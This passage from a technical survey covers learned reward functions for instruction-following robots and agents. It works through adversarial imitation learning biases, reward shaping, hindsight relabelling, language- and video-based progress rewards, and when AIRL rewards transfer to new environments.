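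Their example of the first case has three states, which can stand for the hall, the kitchen and the finished task. The expert goes from the hall to the kitchen and places the cup. The agent goes to the kitchen, returns to the hall, goes to the kitchen again and then places the cup. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step into the kitchen, 2/3 for placing the cup and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99,

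Expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

Agent's loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator has correctly given the step back no reward at all, and the loop still pays better.

A reward of ln D can favor ending early when the task is to keep going. If a walking robot imitates the expert perfectly for 100 steps, so that D is 0.5 throughout, it receives −0.69 per step, or about −44 in total with discounting. A robot that falls over at once, with a D of 0.01, receives only −4.6.

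The sign of the reward can also make a useless discriminator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step of Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot must hop without falling. The agent then earned 0.69 for each step it stayed up. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about the behaviour it should reward.

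*DERAIL* (2020) describes two small tests that expose the bias. In both, the agent can either leave early or keep moving between two states until time runs out. Each step earns 1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward long or short attempts does well on one test and badly on the other.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that a reward that can be positive or negative overcomes both biases. AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), can be either, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to overcome them. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps. A step with D = 0.1 earns a reward of −2.2, so the agent may learn to end its attempts before it learns to imitate.

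Their remedy is to learn what the end of an attempt is worth. After the last step, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. One extra entry in the state marks it, and all the other entries are zero. The discriminator trains on this state as well, from both the expert's attempts and the agent's, and the last step's value includes the learned rewards that follow:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

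Suppose that D is 0.5 for the absorbing state and for every step the expert takes. The expert's direct route then earns 0.69 at every step forever, so it is worth 69.3. The loop earns the same except for a zero on the step back, so it is worth less, at 68.6.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely. Once it learned rewards for the absorbing state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

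The absorbing state matters especially for an instruction-conditioned reward, because "put the cup on the table" calls for a short attempt and "hold the door until I come back" for a long one, and a reward that is always positive or always negative doesn't suit both. But the absorbing state is the same row of zeros whether the cup was placed or smashed, so the discriminator has to tell the two apart from the steps before.

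### Shaping cannot enforce a route

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so it can't fix a final-state reward that ignores the route. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the cup ends up on the table, and the designer tries to enforce "without entering the bedroom" by giving the bedroom a potential of −5. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 when it enters the bedroom and gets 5 back when it leaves, so its total reward is the same as if it had stayed out.

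A potential with memory does no better. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on every state visited so far. If the designer kept the potential at −5 after the robot entered the bedroom, the robot would still get its 5 back at the last step, when the potential returns to zero.

If the designer omits that refund, the detour lowers the robot's total reward by 5, so the robot has a reason to avoid it. But the addition then changes the task, as it must to discourage the detour. The route reward that Ilharco and colleagues gave their navigation agents also changes the task. It rewards the change in nDTW at each step, which resembles shaping with memory, but nothing cancels the final nDTW, so a faithful route receives more reward.

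It is clearer to put the requirement in the task reward and use shaping only to speed up learning. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which the task requires an agent to collect numbered flags in order. The state records which flags the agent has collected, much as a reward machine would. The potential estimates how many steps remain, and it only helps the agent learn the order sooner.

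### Giving failed attempts a goal they reached

Another remedy for sparsity is to change the goal after the attempt, while keeping the same reward function. If a robot told to put the cup on the table leaves it on the counter, the attempt is still a successful example of putting the cup on the counter. *Hindsight experience replay*, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues, stores the attempt under its original goal and again under a goal that it reached. The method recalculates the rewards for the second copy, so the agent learns from a success even if it has never achieved what it was asked to do.

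In the bit puzzle, relabelling raised the limit for DQN from 13 bits to at least 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a distant spot, and lift a box to a point in the air. With a yes-or-no reward, the learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute goals were ones the arm reached later in the same attempt.

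Hindsight Experience Replay reports that when several distance-based rewards replaced the yes-or-no reward, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. The paper suggests that this happened because the distance rewards differed from the actual condition for success, and because they penalised pushing the box the wrong way, which led some agents to learn not to touch it. This result doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, which covers additions to a task reward, not replacements for it.

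Plappert and colleagues later ran the full comparison on a wider set of simulated tasks. Relabelling worked best with sparse rewards, though agents using it could also learn from dense ones. Without relabelling, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from. They think a sparse reward is simpler to predict because the agent only has to separate success from failure. A dense reward also favours heading straight for the goal, even when a robot hand should first get a better grip. Relabelling also adds less to a dense reward, which already distinguishes one failure from another.

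Relabelling requires a reward that the algorithm can recalculate for any goal. An instruction-conditioned discriminator meets this requirement because it accepts any instruction as input. Relabelling also requires a new instruction that fits what happened. In the robot experiments, the goal was a position, which the program could read from the state. In Zhou and Small's navigation experiments, a second network had to write the new instruction.

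The method can also favor bad actions when outcomes depend on chance. Plappert and colleagues describe an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. In hindsight, the action always looks like a perfect way to reach whichever state the agent landed in. A robot that throws a cup and happens to hit the sofa could learn that throwing is how to put a cup on a sofa. The researchers had not seen this problem in practice, but their tasks contained little randomness of this kind.

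## Can language supply rewards for progress?

An agent with a terminal reward gets no feedback until its attempt ends, but the instruction often describes what to do along the way. Since 2019, researchers have trained models to compare an unfinished attempt with the instruction and used the result as a reward at each step. The early models only add to an existing task reward, while some recent ones also detect when the task is done.

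### A reward from the actions so far

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) introduced LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), a classifier that predicts whether an agent's actions so far are related to an instruction. Its only inputs are the instruction and the share of steps on which the agent took each action, so it has no access to the game's screen.

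The researchers tested LEARN on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. Crowd workers wrote instructions for 2,708 three-second clips of people playing, and 6,870 instructions remained after filtering. A positive example pairs the action frequencies from part of a clip with that clip's instruction. A negative example either swaps in an instruction from another clip or replaces the frequencies with random ones.

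The classifier outputs the probabilities that the frequencies f and the instruction are related (p_R) and unrelated (p_U). Their difference serves as a potential, and the agent's extra reward is its discounted change:

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

If p_R rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with γ = 0.99 the agent receives a language reward of about 0.20. The game still gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the language reward, scaled by an adjustable weight, is added to it.

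Goyal and colleagues set 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal, and collected three instructions for each. Over 500,000 training steps, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. That is 69% more, although the paper reports a 60% gain. Agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps. They learned faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one, with no clear difference on the other three.

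The correlations between actions and rewards help explain these results. For "climb down the ladder", the potential tended to fall when the agent more often used any action other than "down", so the reward discouraged irrelevant moves. On the task where the language reward slowed learning, one instruction was "jump once then down", but the potential rose with "left" as much as with "down". Goyal and colleagues found that LEARN generally interpreted "jump" poorly. The game has separate actions for jumping on the spot, left and right, and people probably use similar words for all three.

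### Left then jump, or jump then left

Suppose the instruction is "go left, then jump". One agent moves left for five steps and then jumps for five, while another does the reverse. Both have used each action half the time, so LEARN gives them the same potential at the end. Their action frequencies differ halfway through, but the classifier can't use that difference to determine which action should come first, because its positive examples come from any part of a clip.

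Frequencies also omit the number of actions. One jump in ten steps has the same frequency as ten jumps in a hundred, so LEARN can't enforce "jump once". This did limited harm in the experiments because the game's own reward still determined what counted as success, and the language reward only had to make useful actions more likely.

### What the invariance claim requires

The original shaping theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state. LEARN's potential depends on past actions, which the game state does not record. For their proof, Goyal and colleagues therefore add a count of each action to the state. The potential then depends only on this larger state, so the theorem applies. The counts affect neither the game nor its reward, so a policy that was optimal in the original game remains optimal.

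That policy can ignore the counts. But if the agent doesn't receive them, it may get different language rewards for the same action in the same situation, which could make the reward harder to learn from.

The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero when an attempt ends, but LEARN's formula does not set it to zero at the last step. If the language reward has a large enough weight, an attempt that misses the goal but uses the expected actions can therefore receive more reward than one that reaches the goal through unusual actions.

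### Reading frames instead of counting actions

In *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) replaced LEARN's frequencies with 15 frames from each clip, so their model, Ext-LEARN, could use the ladders and skulls on the screen. Agents completed about 1,760 episodes with Ext-LEARN and about 1,500 with LEARN.

Ext-LEARN's classifier was less accurate than LEARN's (67% against 82%), but the figures may not be comparable. Ext-LEARN's negative examples use instructions for another part of the same playthrough, while some of LEARN's use random frequencies, which are probably easier to reject. Cao and colleagues did not test whether Ext-LEARN can tell the right order from the wrong one.

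An earlier model, PixL2R, is a better test of what the frames contribute. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) trained it on videos of a simulated robot arm pushing buttons, turning taps and opening windows. After l frames of an L-frame video, the target score is l/L if the instruction matches the video and −l/L if it doesn't. The training penalty for a mistake early in the video is therefore small, which makes sense because the first few frames seldom show which task the robot is doing. As with LEARN, the agent receives the discounted change in the score on top of the task reward.

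The researchers tested PixL2R on 16 scenarios in which agents learned much better from a hand-designed progress reward than from a success-only reward. This choice favours any method that rewards progress. PixL2R improved learning with both rewards. With the hand-designed reward, the average numbers of successful episodes were:

| Reward | Successes |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward only | 79.4 |
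| With PixL2R | 126.9 |
| With PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 |
| With PixL2R, order of words removed | 138.3 |
| With PixL2R, order of frames removed | 78.4 |

Removing the order of the frames eliminated the gain, because the input no longer showed which way the robot was moving. But the latest frame alone worked as well as the full sequence, so the reward helped by showing how far the robot had got. Goyal and colleagues warn that this result depends on the tasks, and that earlier frames could matter more where the last frame hides part of the state.

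### Smaller instructions as stepping stones

Another approach rewards the agent for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one. To put a red ball next to a blue box, for example, an agent first has to go to the red ball. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, used two classifiers to find such steps in BabyAI's grid world:

- The termination classifier judges whether a state completes a simple instruction such as "go to the red ball". It is a final-state discriminator, trained in advance on 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each simple instruction.
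- The relevance classifier judges whether a simple instruction helps with the harder one. It learns during training, from the agent's successes.

Whenever the agent succeeds, ELLA records the simple instructions that the agent completed on the way. An early success may include an unnecessary visit to a green key. If the agent later succeeds at the same task without that visit, ELLA keeps only the steps that both attempts share.

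ELLA gives the agent a small bonus the first time it completes each relevant step, so the agent can't earn more by repeating the step. If the agent then completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the end, adjusted for discounting, so a successful attempt has the same discounted return as it would without ELLA. For example, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 given 15 steps before the end requires a deduction of 0.25 / 0.99¹⁵ = 0.29.

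Failed attempts keep their bonuses, because otherwise an agent that had never succeeded would gain nothing overall from making progress. To stop the agent from settling for failure, Mirchandani and colleagues make the bonuses small enough that no failed attempt can earn more than an optimal one.

However, comparing single attempts is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose success is worth 1 and a failed attempt can collect up to 0.5 in bonuses. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and collects no bonuses when it fails averages 0.90. One that succeeds 85% of the time and collects all the bonuses when it fails averages 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, so training would favour the less reliable policy.

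On several tasks, agents trained with ELLA learned faster than agents trained with LEARN or without reward shaping. The bonuses were especially useful for unlocking doors, because an agent exploring at random seldom picks up the right key first. ELLA made no difference on tasks that were barely harder than the simple instructions.

ELLA helped only slightly with two-part commands such as "pick up a purple key and then put the grey box next to the red box". There were more than 1.5 million such commands, so the agent rarely saw the same one twice, and ELLA could not compare successes on the same command. ELLA also ignores the order of the steps, so its bonuses did not help the agent find the right order, which the environment's reward still enforced.

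### Estimating how much of the task is done

More recent models receive a video and an instruction and estimate the fraction of the task completed. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that a general vision-language model can do this without extra training. Its method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), gives the model 30 frames of an attempt and asks for a completion percentage for each. The prompt, reproduced in *ROVER* (2025), allows negative percentages if the robot has made things worse than they were at the start.

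When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was succeeding. GVL therefore shuffles them, except for the first, which shows where the attempt began. The model then has to judge progress from the content of each frame. But shuffling requires the complete video, so GVL suits recorded attempts better than attempts in progress.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller model that can score an attempt as it happens. The target score after t of a video's T frames is t/T, or zero if the instruction belongs to another video. The training videos show only successes, so the researchers create failures by playing part of a video backwards. If a video of a robot grasping a cup reverses just after the grasp, the robot seems to drop the cup, and the target score falls.

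Both methods equate progress with elapsed time, which assumes that the robot advances steadily. *SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) shows that this assumption can fail badly when a robot folds T-shirts. Flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or many, so the same flat shirt could receive a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

SARM (stage-aware reward modeling) instead uses videos that people have divided into stages. Each stage receives a fixed share of the total, based on its average share of the time:

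| Stage | Share of task | Progress when complete |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

With SARM, a flat shirt that is ready to fold always scores 0.35, though progress within a stage still rises with time. However, every new task needs its own stages and annotations. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this by classifying each segment of an attempt into 22 types of action that many tasks share.

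Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which Luo and colleagues later tested in *CriticHack*, is a reward model that can learn from failed attempts even if nobody has labelled them with a percentage of progress. It was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. On successful attempts, it learns to predict progress, with elapsed time as the label. It also learns to pick the better of two attempts, so a failed attempt can be used if it is known to have gone better or worse than another. Its training also includes reversed videos and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

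### A clock would pass the usual test

Researchers often test a progress model by measuring how closely its scores rise with time in successful videos. A model that simply counted frames would get a perfect result. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured how well models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. In both tests, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

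| Model | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The comparisons and failed attempts doubled Robometer's ranking score but barely changed its agreement with time. A model can therefore track progress in successful attempts almost perfectly and still give unreliable rewards to a robot that often fails.

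ReWiND's low ranking score here also depends on the setting. On the simulated tasks in its own paper, it ranked attempts with a correlation of 0.82, which fell to 0.56 without the reversed videos. The model in that paper was trained on demonstrations from the same simulator.

SARM, which trains on each task separately, did best on a task it was trained for. When Chen and colleagues used progress scores to sort 36 real folding attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, SARM sorted 35 correctly, ReWiND 27 and GVL 11.

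### Paying for the score or for its change

These systems turn their scores into training signals in different ways:

| System | What training uses |
|---|---|
| LEARN, PixL2R | change in the score, added to the task reward |
| ELLA | a bonus for each relevant step, subtracted again after a success |
| GVL, SARM | change in the score, as a weight on demonstrated actions |
| ReWiND | the score itself at every step, plus a bonus for success |
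| Robometer | estimated progress at every step, in the recipe that Luo and colleagues tested |

Using the score itself as the reward changes the task, since a robot can collect reward by lingering near the goal. ReWiND ends the attempt and adds a bonus when a person confirms success. The size of the bonus then determines whether the robot earns more by finishing than by waiting.

GVL and SARM avoid this problem because their policies only copy recorded actions. GVL gives each action a weight of exp(k(v′ − v)), where v and v′ are the scores before and after the action and k is a constant. With k = 10, an action that raises the score by 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. SARM gives no weight to actions after which the score falls. A wrong score can still make the robot copy the wrong examples, but the robot can't search for new behaviour that the model overrates.

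### What robots gained

The best evidence that progress rewards help exploration comes from comparisons with a success-only reward. On eight simulated tasks that were new to the robot, agents trained with ReWiND reached 79% success after 100,000 steps, while agents that received only the success bonus stayed near zero. Liang and colleagues chose two simulated tasks that agents could eventually learn from a success-only reward, and found that agents rewarded by a version of Robometer needed only a quarter to half as much practice.

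On physical robots, Zhang and colleagues raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68% with an hour of practice. With Robometer, a pretrained robot policy improved from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, the same policy reached 55% on the single-stage task and 20% on the two-stage task.

SARM's gains came from choosing better examples to imitate. The figures are success rates in percent over 12 trials:

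| Training | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations equally | 8 | 0 |
| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes | 58 | 0 |
| Weighting by ReWiND | 50 | 25 |
| Weighting by SARM | 83 | 67 |

Robots trained on the same 200 hours of demonstrations performed very differently depending on how the demonstrations were weighted. For the flat shirt, ReWiND's weights did no better than discarding slow demonstrations.

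GVL's weights improved performance on four of seven real tasks and left one unchanged, but success fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 at opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 at removing gears. Ma and colleagues attribute the declines to a camera that could not show progress clearly. GVL's scores had also correlated poorly with time on these two tasks, so checking them before training could have given some warning.

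### Progress while breaking the instruction

A robot can approach its goal while disobeying its instruction. If the instruction is "put the cup on the kitchen table without entering the bedroom", a robot that carries the cup through the bedroom may still look closer to finishing with each frame. A model can learn to recognise lost progress from reversed videos and a different task from mismatched instructions, but neither trains it to recognise the right task done by a forbidden route.

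Even a model that lowers its score when the robot enters the bedroom may not deter the robot. If the reward is the change in score, the robot gets back what it lost on entering once the score recovers, as with a shaping potential. The penalty lasts only if the score stays low, which requires the model to retain the information that the robot went through the bedroom. Robometer scores only eight frames at a time, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its memory of important past events. They also note that it hasn't been trained to predict dangerous states.

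Skipped steps cause similar errors. In one failed attempt, a robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, while SARM detected that the shirt was not folded.

Repetitive tasks are difficult for another reason. Ma and colleagues point out that their test suits tasks whose frames have only one possible order, unlike wiping and stirring. The third stroke of a cloth may look just like the first, so a single frame can't show how much wiping is left.

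Confusing one object with another can do more damage, because the agent then practises the wrong task. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer did better at matching videos to instructions in Liang and colleagues' tests, but Luo and colleagues found that using it as the reward in training made robots open the wrong drawer more often. Robometer's own training data includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but most of these probably show an unrelated task, which is much easier to reject than the drawer next to the right one.

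## What does a learned state-based reward leave undecided?

A learned reward can produce perfect behaviour in the training environment and still fail elsewhere, because many different rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training. Examples of finished tasks also often fit several meanings of the instruction, so they don't settle which one was intended.

### A shaped reward after a door closes

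Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward without changing the best policy. Demonstrations show only behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning generally can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, as Fu, Luo and Levine explain in the AIRL paper. This ambiguity can cause harm only when the environment changes.

Suppose a robot in the hall has to go to the kitchen. The left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the bedroom, and another door joins the bedroom to the kitchen. The true reward is 1 in the kitchen, where the attempt ends, and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the value of being in the kitchen is 1, and the value of being in the hall or the bedroom is 0.9. Now suppose that the algorithm learns the true reward shaped with these values, and stores it as a score for each action in each room:

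| Room and action | Leads to | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, left door | kitchen | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Hall, right door | bedroom | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| Bedroom, door to the kitchen | kitchen | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Kitchen | end of the attempt | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In this flat the learned reward works. The robot takes the left door and earns 0, and any other route earns less.

Then someone locks the left door, so pushing it leaves the robot in the hall. The learned reward for pushing is still 0, while the route through the bedroom earns −0.09. The robot therefore maximizes the learned reward by pushing at the locked door forever. Under the true reward, pushing earns 0 and the bedroom route earns 0.81.

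The mistake was to base the change in potential on the action instead of its result. If the reward depended on the room the robot reached, each push would earn −0.09, for a total of −0.9, and the bedroom route would have the higher return. The shaping theorem guarantees this because it holds in any environment.

### What AIRL's theorems guarantee

Fu, Luo and Levine call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward no matter how the environment's dynamics change. They prove two theorems about tasks whose true reward depends only on the state.

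According to one theorem, if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that also depends only on the state and explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward plus a constant. This holds only if a chain of links connects every state to every other, where two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state.

The proof is easiest to follow when each action has a single outcome. Any shaping left in a state-only reward must add the same amount for every action in a given state, so all the states the robot can reach from there in one step must have the same potential. If links connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and the shaping is a constant.

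A chessboard shows what can go wrong without the links. A robot that must move to a neighbouring square at every step always alternates between white and black. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward could include an extra 0.9 on white squares and −1 on black ones, and no demonstration would contradict it, because the extra reward has the same discounted total on every route from the same start. If a new environment lets the robot stand still, it can stop on a white square and collect the extra 0.9 at each step. Letting it stand still during training would have linked the two colours and ruled this reward out.

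According to the other theorem, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Such a reward can't depend on the action. In an environment where every action in a room leads to the same place, the true reward makes all these actions equally good, so a learned reward that favours one of them changes the policy. But the theorem is too strong, because it also excludes rewards that depend on the next state. The shaped reward that depends on the room reached is a counterexample, since it works whichever doors are locked.

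### A shifted maze and a disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version that also received actions learned a shaped advantage. When the researchers changed the transitions, an agent trained on the state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the state-action reward did barely better than random.

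In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going left around a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the point had to go right instead. Only the version of AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a new agent to the goal. Rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to repeat the old path, which was now blocked.

For the other test, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. These are the average scores over five runs:

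| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Training on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Reusing GAIL's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. It did not move forward with the other learned rewards or with GAIL's policy.

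GAIL's score isn't comparable to the others because its policy had no chance to adapt to the lost legs. GAN-GCL, which judges whole trajectories, did poorly even before the change. The best evidence for the state-only restriction is therefore the difference between AIRL's scores with and without it. Even the better version earned only about 41% as much as training on the true reward.

### A portable reward cannot price actions

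AIRL's reward can transfer to environments with different dynamics because it depends only on the state, but this also limits which instructions it can enforce. It can enforce "carry the cup slowly" only if the state includes speed, and "grip it gently" only if the state includes force. The reward then scores an action's effect in the next state, so it remains valid when the same action has a different effect.

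Adding such readings works only if the designer knows what to record. If the demonstrator cared about something that appears only in the actions, such as saving effort, the true reward is not a function of the state, so the theorem does not apply.

LangGoalIRL, Zhou and Small's navigation system, learns a reward from states and actions together, so AIRL's guarantee does not apply to it. Zhou and Small's comparison in new buildings does not show whether the missing guarantee matters, because they did not retrain the agents there.

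AGILE's discriminator receives only states, but the theorem doesn't cover it either, because it learns from goal states rather than an expert's choices. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the discriminator learns some form of shaped reward, because it made a sparse task easier to learn. If it gives extra rewards for near misses, and these don't cancel as potential-based shaping terms do, they could mislead an agent after the environment changes.

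### Why AIRL's reward often failed to transfer

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Some of them had replaced its original learning algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and gives the agent a bonus for varied actions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, whose work on AIRL as an imitator favoured SAC, argue that SAC is the wrong choice for recovering a reward. They derive an extra term in the reward it recovers:

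γα E[log π(a′ | s′)]

Here α is the weight of the bonus for varied actions, and the average is over the next state and action. The term depends on the policy, and therefore on the environment in which the policy was optimal. The derivation assumes that the expert maximised reward alone, while the learner maximised reward plus the bonus. If both had maximised the same bonus with the same weight, the term would cancel.

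Their solution uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, while AIRL learns the reward, and then uses SAC to train a new agent on the finished reward. They tested this combination on three changes of maze, on the ant with disabled legs, and on an ant with legs twice as long. In all five tests, it performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Using PPO in both phases also worked well in one maze, but was clearly worse than the combination in the other four tests. The 2017 ant's low score may therefore be partly due to the algorithm that retrained it, as well as to the reward.

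Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose a replacement for AIRL's condition on links between states. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, let I be the identity matrix, and let n be the number of states. They argue that AIRL can recover a state-only reward if

rank(P − I) = n − 1

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) modelled the unknown P as a random matrix and proved that this condition holds with high probability when there are many states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states supported this result. They conclude that the poor transfer comes from the learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL itself. They also explain SAC's failure differently, arguing that learning from an older policy's experience makes the updates noisier.

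However, the links and the rank condition are not enough, even together, when outcomes are random. Suppose three rooms form a ring and, whatever the robot does, it is equally likely to stay put or move to the next room. Links connect all three rooms, and P − I has the required rank of 2. But the robot's actions have no effect, so every reward fits its behaviour equally well.

A reward can be recovered only if different actions have different effects, but P averages over the actions. The random-matrix result is therefore weak evidence about whether AIRL can find the true reward. The experiments with PPO and SAC don't depend on that result and are the more useful part of both papers.

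### Demonstrations from two environments

Demonstrating the same task in different environments can also remove the ambiguity. In the example with the locked door, the shaped reward made pushing the door better than going through the bedroom. If the expert also demonstrates the task with the door locked, and goes through the bedroom, that reward no longer explains the expert's behavior.

Each environment has its own family of shaped rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. With two environments, only the rewards in both families remain possible. If the environments differ in the right way, these rewards differ from the true reward only by a constant. This works even for rewards that depend on actions, so it avoids AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards.

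Earlier work found an exact condition under which a learned reward transfers to new environments, but it assumed perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is not enough when the policy has to be estimated from demonstrations. In their two-state example, the expert prefers one of the states. In one environment the next state is random whatever the expert does, and in the other a single action shifts the odds very slightly. The exact condition holds, but the expert's behaviour also looks almost optimal for the opposite preference. An agent that learns this reversed reward will leave the preferred state as soon as a new environment allows it.

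Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ by an angle θ between their families of shaping terms. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on it in any new environment falls short of the best possible result by at most

ε = C ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where C depends on the task. Reducing the angle from 60° to 10° makes this bound about 33 times as large. The geometry resembles finding a point where two lines cross: if the lines are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

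The bound is very loose. With the usual bonus for varied actions, C grows exponentially as γ approaches 1. With four actions and γ = 0.9, one of its factors alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. But the bound describes the worst case, and the pattern it predicts did appear in a grid world. Two experts demonstrated the same task, one with wind from the north and one with wind from the east. As the wind got stronger, the angle between the environments grew, and the learned reward worked better both with wind from the south and in a windless grid where the actions had changed places.

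Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert carries over to sufficiently similar environments. In all their results, the states and actions stay the same and only the consequences of actions change, as when someone locks a door. But a new house also looks different. LC-RL learned from many houses and scored only the agent's view, yet it did much worse in new ones, so recognising unfamiliar scenes is probably a separate problem.

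### Does "above" mean "directly above"?

A learned reward can transfer perfectly and still encode the wrong meaning of an instruction. In GridLU, "above" means "immediately above", and AGILE's discriminator had to infer this from goal states. But every goal state with a red circle immediately above a blue square also fits the broader meaning, "somewhere higher up".

Having more examples helps to decide between the two meanings. On a 5 × 5 grid, there are 250 ways to place the circle in a higher row than the square, and only 20 of them put it immediately above. If the broader meaning were correct and the examples were random, the chance that all eight would show the circle immediately above the square is 0.08⁸, or about two in a billion. Negative examples also help, because whenever the agent leaves the circle two rows above the square, that state enters the discriminator's training data as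 a failure, and no goal example shows that arrangement.

The discriminator must also learn whether the agent's position matters, which depends on the instruction. In 840 of GridLU's 990 instructions, the agent may stand anywhere at the end, while the other 150 are about where it stands. In the shape-building task, the researchers' count of correct states includes all 25 agent positions and, when there are four irrelevant blocks, all 5,985 ways to place them. If every example had shown the agent beside the finished shape, the discriminator could have learned to require the agent to be there.

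This problem is harder to avoid with a real camera. If a person photographs cups on tables, the pictures contain no robot arm, but every image the robot records may contain one. An adversarial discriminator can then separate the two sets by detecting the arm and ignoring the cup. Bahdanau and colleagues expected that a version of AGILE for realistic scenes would have to learn to ignore the agent's body and any difference in viewpoint.

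### Asking about the doubtful cases

A person can also settle the meaning by answering questions. The method by Netanyahu and colleagues, Graph-based Equivalence Mappings (GEM), starts from a single demonstration, such as the triangle that ends up between a circle and a square. It represents a goal as a graph that connects the pairs of objects whose relationship matters. The reward is the average of a learned score for each connected pair:

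R(s, G) = (1/|E|) Σ r(x_i, x_j)

Here E is the set of connections in the graph G, and x_i and x_j are the states of the two objects. A connection can also depend only on distance or only on direction.

GEM first uses a version of AIRL to learn a reward in which every pair is connected. It then repeats these steps:

1. It proposes a change, such as removing the connection between the circle and the square, and retrains the reward to match.
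2. It looks for an arrangement that scores high under the new reward and low under the old one. Here it might move the square far away.
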